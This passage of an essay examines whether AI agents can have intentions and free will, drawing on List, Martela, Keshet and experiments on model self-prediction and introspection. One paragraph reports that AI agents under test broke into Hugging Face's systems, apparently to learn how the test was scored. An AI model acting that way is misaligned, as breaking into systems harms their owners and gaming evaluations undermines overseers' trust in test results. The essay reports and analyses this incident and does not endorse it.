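These tests need an accurate causal model, which can be hard to get. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends whatever content a model of the user predicts will get the most clicks. People worry that such systems will push users towards extreme opinions because users with extreme opinions are easier to predict. An earlier analysis concluded that this design would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if engineers built the user model from records of how people had reacted to recommendations,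 a change in how recommendations influence people would also change what the system recommends. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system's influence on opinions would then be directed. If the engineers got the predictions another way, the influence might be incidental. The original diagram fits both cases, so settling the question would require finding out how the engineers had made the model.

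Investigators often have to infer a motive from records instead. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It reported in August that, based on what the agents did and wrote, their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. To apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, an investigator would also need to know whether the agents would still have broken in if they had already understood the scoring.

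## Can AI systems make free choices on these accounts?

Knowing what an AI agent intended doesn't tell an investigator whether it could have done anything else. Suppose Ada has to be in the new city by noon on Saturday to see a flat, and asks an AI assistant to book her journey. The assistant combines a language model, which produces text one piece at a time, with software that carries out certain commands (tool calls) when they appear in the text. One tool books a train and another books a coach. The model writes that the train arrives at 11:20 and the coach at 12:15, then writes the command that books the train.

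In the 2025 version of *Can AI systems have free will?*, List says that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

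These conditions match distinctions that courts already draw. A judge holds someone responsible for a planned crime but not for harm done while sleepwalking, and needn't believe that anyone can break the laws of nature to do so.

List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we explain its behaviour well when we assume that it does. This need not make freedom a matter of interpretation, because the success of the explanation can be evidence that the system meets the conditions without being what makes it meet them. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes her able to drive.

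For the second condition, List uses the same argument as with the taxi driver, and the same doubt applies. To explain why the assistant booked the train rather than the coach, we may only need to assume that it would have booked the coach if the coach had arrived in time instead.

### What it takes to control an action

List defines control with two counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if things were different. A mental state controls an action if both are true:

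1. Without that state, the agent would not perform the action.
2. With that state, the agent would also perform the action in other, similar circumstances.

When List raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" meets both conditions. The exact state of his brain does not, because he would still have raised his arm if one neuron had fired slightly later.

Engineers could test the assistant in the same way. If its "belief" that only the train arrives in time controls the booking, the assistant should book the coach when they swap the arrival times, but still book the train when they reword Ada's request or list the coach first. If it uses whichever tool comes first in the list, the order of the list controls the booking, and its supposed goal doesn't explain the choice.

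Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran thousands of experiments of this kind by editing prompts. Google's model Gemma misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A false belief can explain this error, since the names might mislead a hurried programmer too. In another case, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB requests, but never with two other programming languages. A habit from training explains this better than any goal. So a system may control some of its actions in List's sense and not others, as people do.

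### Deterministic code, predictability and chess

List doesn't think that deterministic code rules out free will. He holds that the assistant's freedom, like Ada's, depends on what is possible given the agential description, even if each operation in the computer fixes the next. Any free will would belong to the whole system rather than the computer chip, just as Ada, rather than her brain, makes her decisions.

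List does not think a free agent has to be unpredictable either. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can always predict that he will order a soft drink, but he still chooses it. He also allows that an agent might act only when someone prompts it, and he compares such an agent to a hibernating animal when it is between prompts.

List does exclude very simple systems. He attributes free will to something only if treating it as a choosing agent explains it better than not doing so, and he thinks thermostats and chess computers fail this test. We can describe a chess computer as following a rule that assigns a next position to every position, without mentioning choices. But he concedes in a footnote that if we have to mention the program's objective to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the choice. This seems to undermine his verdict on chess, because the practical way to describe a strong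 chess program, as with AlphaGo, is by its goal. List should probably grant such programs a little free will, as McCarthy did, or say what else they lack.

### Martela on Voyager and a killer drone

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies the three conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a means of acting. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two cases. Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, sets itself tasks, writes programs to carry them out and revises the programs when they fail. The "Spitenik" is a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela concludes that both meet all three conditions, because we have to assume they have free will to understand and predict them. He calls this functional free will. According to ZME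 Science's *Does AI have free will?*, the concept leaves aside whether we are "truly free".

Voyager is the better example because people can observe its behaviour. If it makes a stone pickaxe before looking for iron, the natural explanation is that it wants iron and that a wooden pickaxe can't mine it. To show control, an experimenter could change the game so that a wooden pickaxe could mine iron, and see whether Voyager stopped making stone ones. Nobody can run such a test on the Spitenik. We can use the story to work out how to describe a drone that behaved in that way, but it isn't evidence that any drone does.

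### Does random sampling add a choice?

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A separate procedure called decoding then picks one. Suppose the assistant is about to write the name of the tool, and "train" has a probability of 0.7 and "coach" 0.3. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so the assistant would book the train every time it received the same input. Sampling picks at random, according to the probabilities.

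Developers can make sampling more or less random with a setting called temperature, *T*. With these two options,

P(train) = 0.7^(1/*T*) ÷ [0.7^(1/*T*) + 0.3^(1/*T*)].

| Temperature | Chance of booking the train | Chance of booking the coach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |

Greedy decoding doesn't take a choice away from the assistant, if it had one. The assistant would still book the coach if the coach arrived earlier, so it is in the same position as the route planner. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, deliberately set the temperature to zero to show that a deterministic model could have a compatibilist kind of free will. Porter gave a model moral dilemmas, then added personal relationships or social pressure to see whether it would revise its judgements, and counts such revisions as responsiveness to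 reasons. That interpretation needs further tests, because a model that changes its answer under social pressure may just be giving in.

Sampling doesn't obviously add a choice either. Computers usually get their "random" numbers from a deterministic program, so sampling need not involve physical chance. Sampling does create the kind of fork List describes, because the assistant's goals and beliefs may be the same whether it books the train or the coach. But sampling at a temperature of 1 would make Ada late on three Saturdays out of ten, for no reason that the assistant or anyone else could give.

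It also matters where the randomness enters. Suppose the assistant writes a plan before the command. Sampling may affect which plan it writes, but if the command nearly always follows the plan, the plan still controls the booking. If the assistant writes "I will book the train" and then books the coach 30% of the time, the plan doesn't control the booking, and List's second counterfactual is false.

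### Keshet's requirement of commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) agrees that free will isn't randomness and doesn't require indeterminism, but denies that language models make choices at any temperature. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who has intentionality of her own, can commit herself to what she does, and can regard her actions as hers. He identifies this agency with the free will that matters for responsibility, and thinks language models lack it.

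Intentionality here means being *about* something. If someone sees a shape in a yard and thinks "There is a dog", her thought is about a dog, and she is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer reading of 22 degrees seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet puts language models in the same category. They learn from text which words tend to follow which, without dealing with the things the words refer to. Some models also process images or sound, but he cites evidence that they still rely mainly on text.

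Keshet's example of commitment is a promise. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she has broken it and answer for that. A language model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. He thinks the same is true of models that write out intermediate steps. They may produce several lines of reasoning and select one, but he regards this as further statistical selection rather than weighing reasons.

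List has a good reply to the claim that AI systems are all statistics, which is that a purely physical description of Ada would leave out her beliefs too. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann's suggestion that a system trained only to predict text might develop something like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world improves its predictions. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that encode places and dates.

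Keshet could answer that a map also encodes places, and its contents mean nothing to it. But a map doesn't use its contents to do anything. If the assistant books the wrong ticket because it stored the wrong arrival time, "mistaken" seems about as apt as "malfunctioning". Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn by predicting the next word of existing text and use sampling only afterwards, but developers often train agents further by letting them generate whole attempts at a task and rewarding the successful ones. This gives a reason to attribute goals to a model that doesn't depend on how people read its output, though it doesn't prove that the model's states mean anything to it.

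The point about commitment is harder to answer. Suppose the assistant tells Ada that it will watch for cheaper tickets until Friday, but the next conversation starts without any record of this. The assistant then doesn't treat the promise as a reason to do anything. Memory could preserve the record, but the assistant would also have to act on it even when something more convenient came up.

List could grant all this and say that it concerns responsibility. In his view, responsibility requires moral agency as well as free will, and many animals have free will without moral agency. So some language models could have free will in List's sense even if Keshet is right that they aren't responsible for anything. The two would still disagree about whether a model ever acts for a reason. Experiments that swap arrival times or reword requests can help answer that question, although Keshet would probably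 say that they show only how the system behaves.

### Can the system revise its ultimate ends?

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List conflates two kinds of freedom. It distinguishes three levels: functional autonomy, robust free will and moral responsibility. On its account, a system that meets List's conditions may have only functional autonomy, because robust free will also requires the ability to revise its ultimate ends in light of its values. The paper argues that this ability presupposes consciousness and the reactive attitudes that Strawson described, so no current AI system has it.

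People and current agents do differ on the condition about ends. Voyager sets its own tasks, but its developers gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as it could. It has no way to conclude that discovery isn't worth pursuing, whereas Ada could come to think that she has cared too much about her career.

List can reply that people don't normally need this ability to make a free choice. Someone who could never stop putting her family first might still choose freely between two jobs. It is also unclear why revising an end should require consciousness. A program could replace its main goal whenever that goal kept conflicting with its other standards, and it wouldn't obviously have to feel anything. A defender of the consciousness requirement might say that this isn't revision in the light of real values, but would need an account of real values that doesn't just assume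 consciousness.

They also warn of "algorithmic responsibility evasion". If the assistant books the coach and Ada misses the viewing, its developers might say the assistant made its own choice. List's theory doesn't support this excuse. He thinks companies can have free will too, but nobody infers that their directors are never to blame. The warning is still reasonable, because people may make that inference about AI developers. The article from Aalto University on Martela's work suggests that moral responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself", although it adds that free will isn't sufficient for responsibility.

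### Do language models know themselves better than observers do?

Keshet says there is no evidence that language models have a first-person perspective. Researchers can't test for that directly, but they can test for self-knowledge that an observer couldn't get by watching, which often goes with it. Ada, for example, may know things about what she will do that her friend couldn't learn even if he watched her for another fifteen years. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the claim that language models have such self-knowledge the privileged access hypothesis.

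*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Models were asked about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second letter of the answer would be, or whether they would pick the option that made more money. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a different model on the same number and kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on new tasks, without letting either write out any reasoning before answering.

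| What the models predicted | The model itself | A different model with the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's answers | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% correct | 36.6% correct (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B would give in when a user challenged it | 74.5% correct | 76.5% correct (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o is the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama itself did. More examples didn't close the gap. The team also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

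The advantage disappeared when models predicted whether they would give in to a challenge, as the last row shows. Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting a feature of a long response, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. This matters for agents like Ada's assistant, whose tasks may take many steps.

Another possible explanation for the advantage is similarity. Ada's identical twin might predict her well just by asking what she herself would do. Likewise, a language model may predict similar models well, and no model is more similar to it than itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' judgements, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities they gave to sentences. Once similarity was taken into account, a model's judgements matched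 its own probabilities no better than those of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but doesn't treat these results as evidence that they are aware of their own processing.

### Later tests of privileged access

Some later studies support Binder and colleagues. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe three aspects of how a model works inside, including how its output depends on parts of its input. Each model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when they were more capable. The trained models also needed only 0.8% of the training data to match a simpler method that looked up similar examples. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in every model family tested, a model's explanations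 of its answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in other families.

Other studies found no advantage. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models whether a sentence had come from a low or a high sampling temperature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. This failure is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because temperature acts on the probabilities only after the network has calculated them. A model can detect its temperature only from the text it has already produced, which another model can also read.

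The result from Karvonen and colleagues counts more heavily against the hypothesis. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same task for the other. Both improved, but neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. This result counts for more because knowing what would change one's answer is closer to knowing one's reasons than knowing the answer's second letter is. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed, which seems right. Results for small models or models from 2024 may not hold for the strongest current agents.

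Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even privileged access wouldn't be enough for introspection in a strong sense. The model would also have to represent its own states *as* its states, which they call second-order computation. They re-examined studies in which models seemed to report on their internal activity. In one, a model had to judge how strongly it held on to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt said it was Rome. Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three categories 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw little more than the words "France" and "Rome" got 50%, so the model could have succeeded without introspecting.

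Singh and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Jack Lindsey, who had added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Two models that had detected real injections often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Both models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of trial when the researchers offered "the text manipulated me" as a possible answer.

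The models may therefore have noticed only that something was unusual. That could still involve a vaguer kind of self-monitoring, just as someone who can't tell whether a boat or an ear infection is making her dizzy still knows that she feels dizzy. Singh and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models lack introspection.

### Self-prediction without deliberation or consciousness

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its answer by simulating it. If asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then report "u". Similarly, if Ada asked a route planner what it would recommend with the motorway closed, it could run its usual comparison and report the result. The planner would probably predict its own recommendations better than a different program that had only seen examples of them. It would have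 privileged access in this sense, but nobody would conclude that it was conscious.

Simulation also resembles the transparency Moran described, because Ada too can say what she will do without examining evidence about herself. But she makes up her mind in answering. When a model in these experiments predicts that its answer will begin in a certain way, the prediction doesn't commit it to anything. The researchers run the original prompt separately, and the prediction is wrong about half the time.

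Deliberation doesn't require accurate self-prediction either. The assistant can compare arrival times without predicting which ticket it will book. Pereboom's conditions on deliberation don't require anyone to predict her own choices better than her friends can, so the assistant, if it has beliefs at all, might meet them and still fail every test of privileged access.

None of these experiments measured whether a model has experiences. List thinks consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A system might choose and control its actions without feeling anything, and a passive system might have experiences without making choices. The failures in these tests therefore don't count against his view that an AI system could have free will. Passing the tests wouldn't satisfy Keshet, because a model might always predict its next tool call correctly and still not regard the call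 as its own act.
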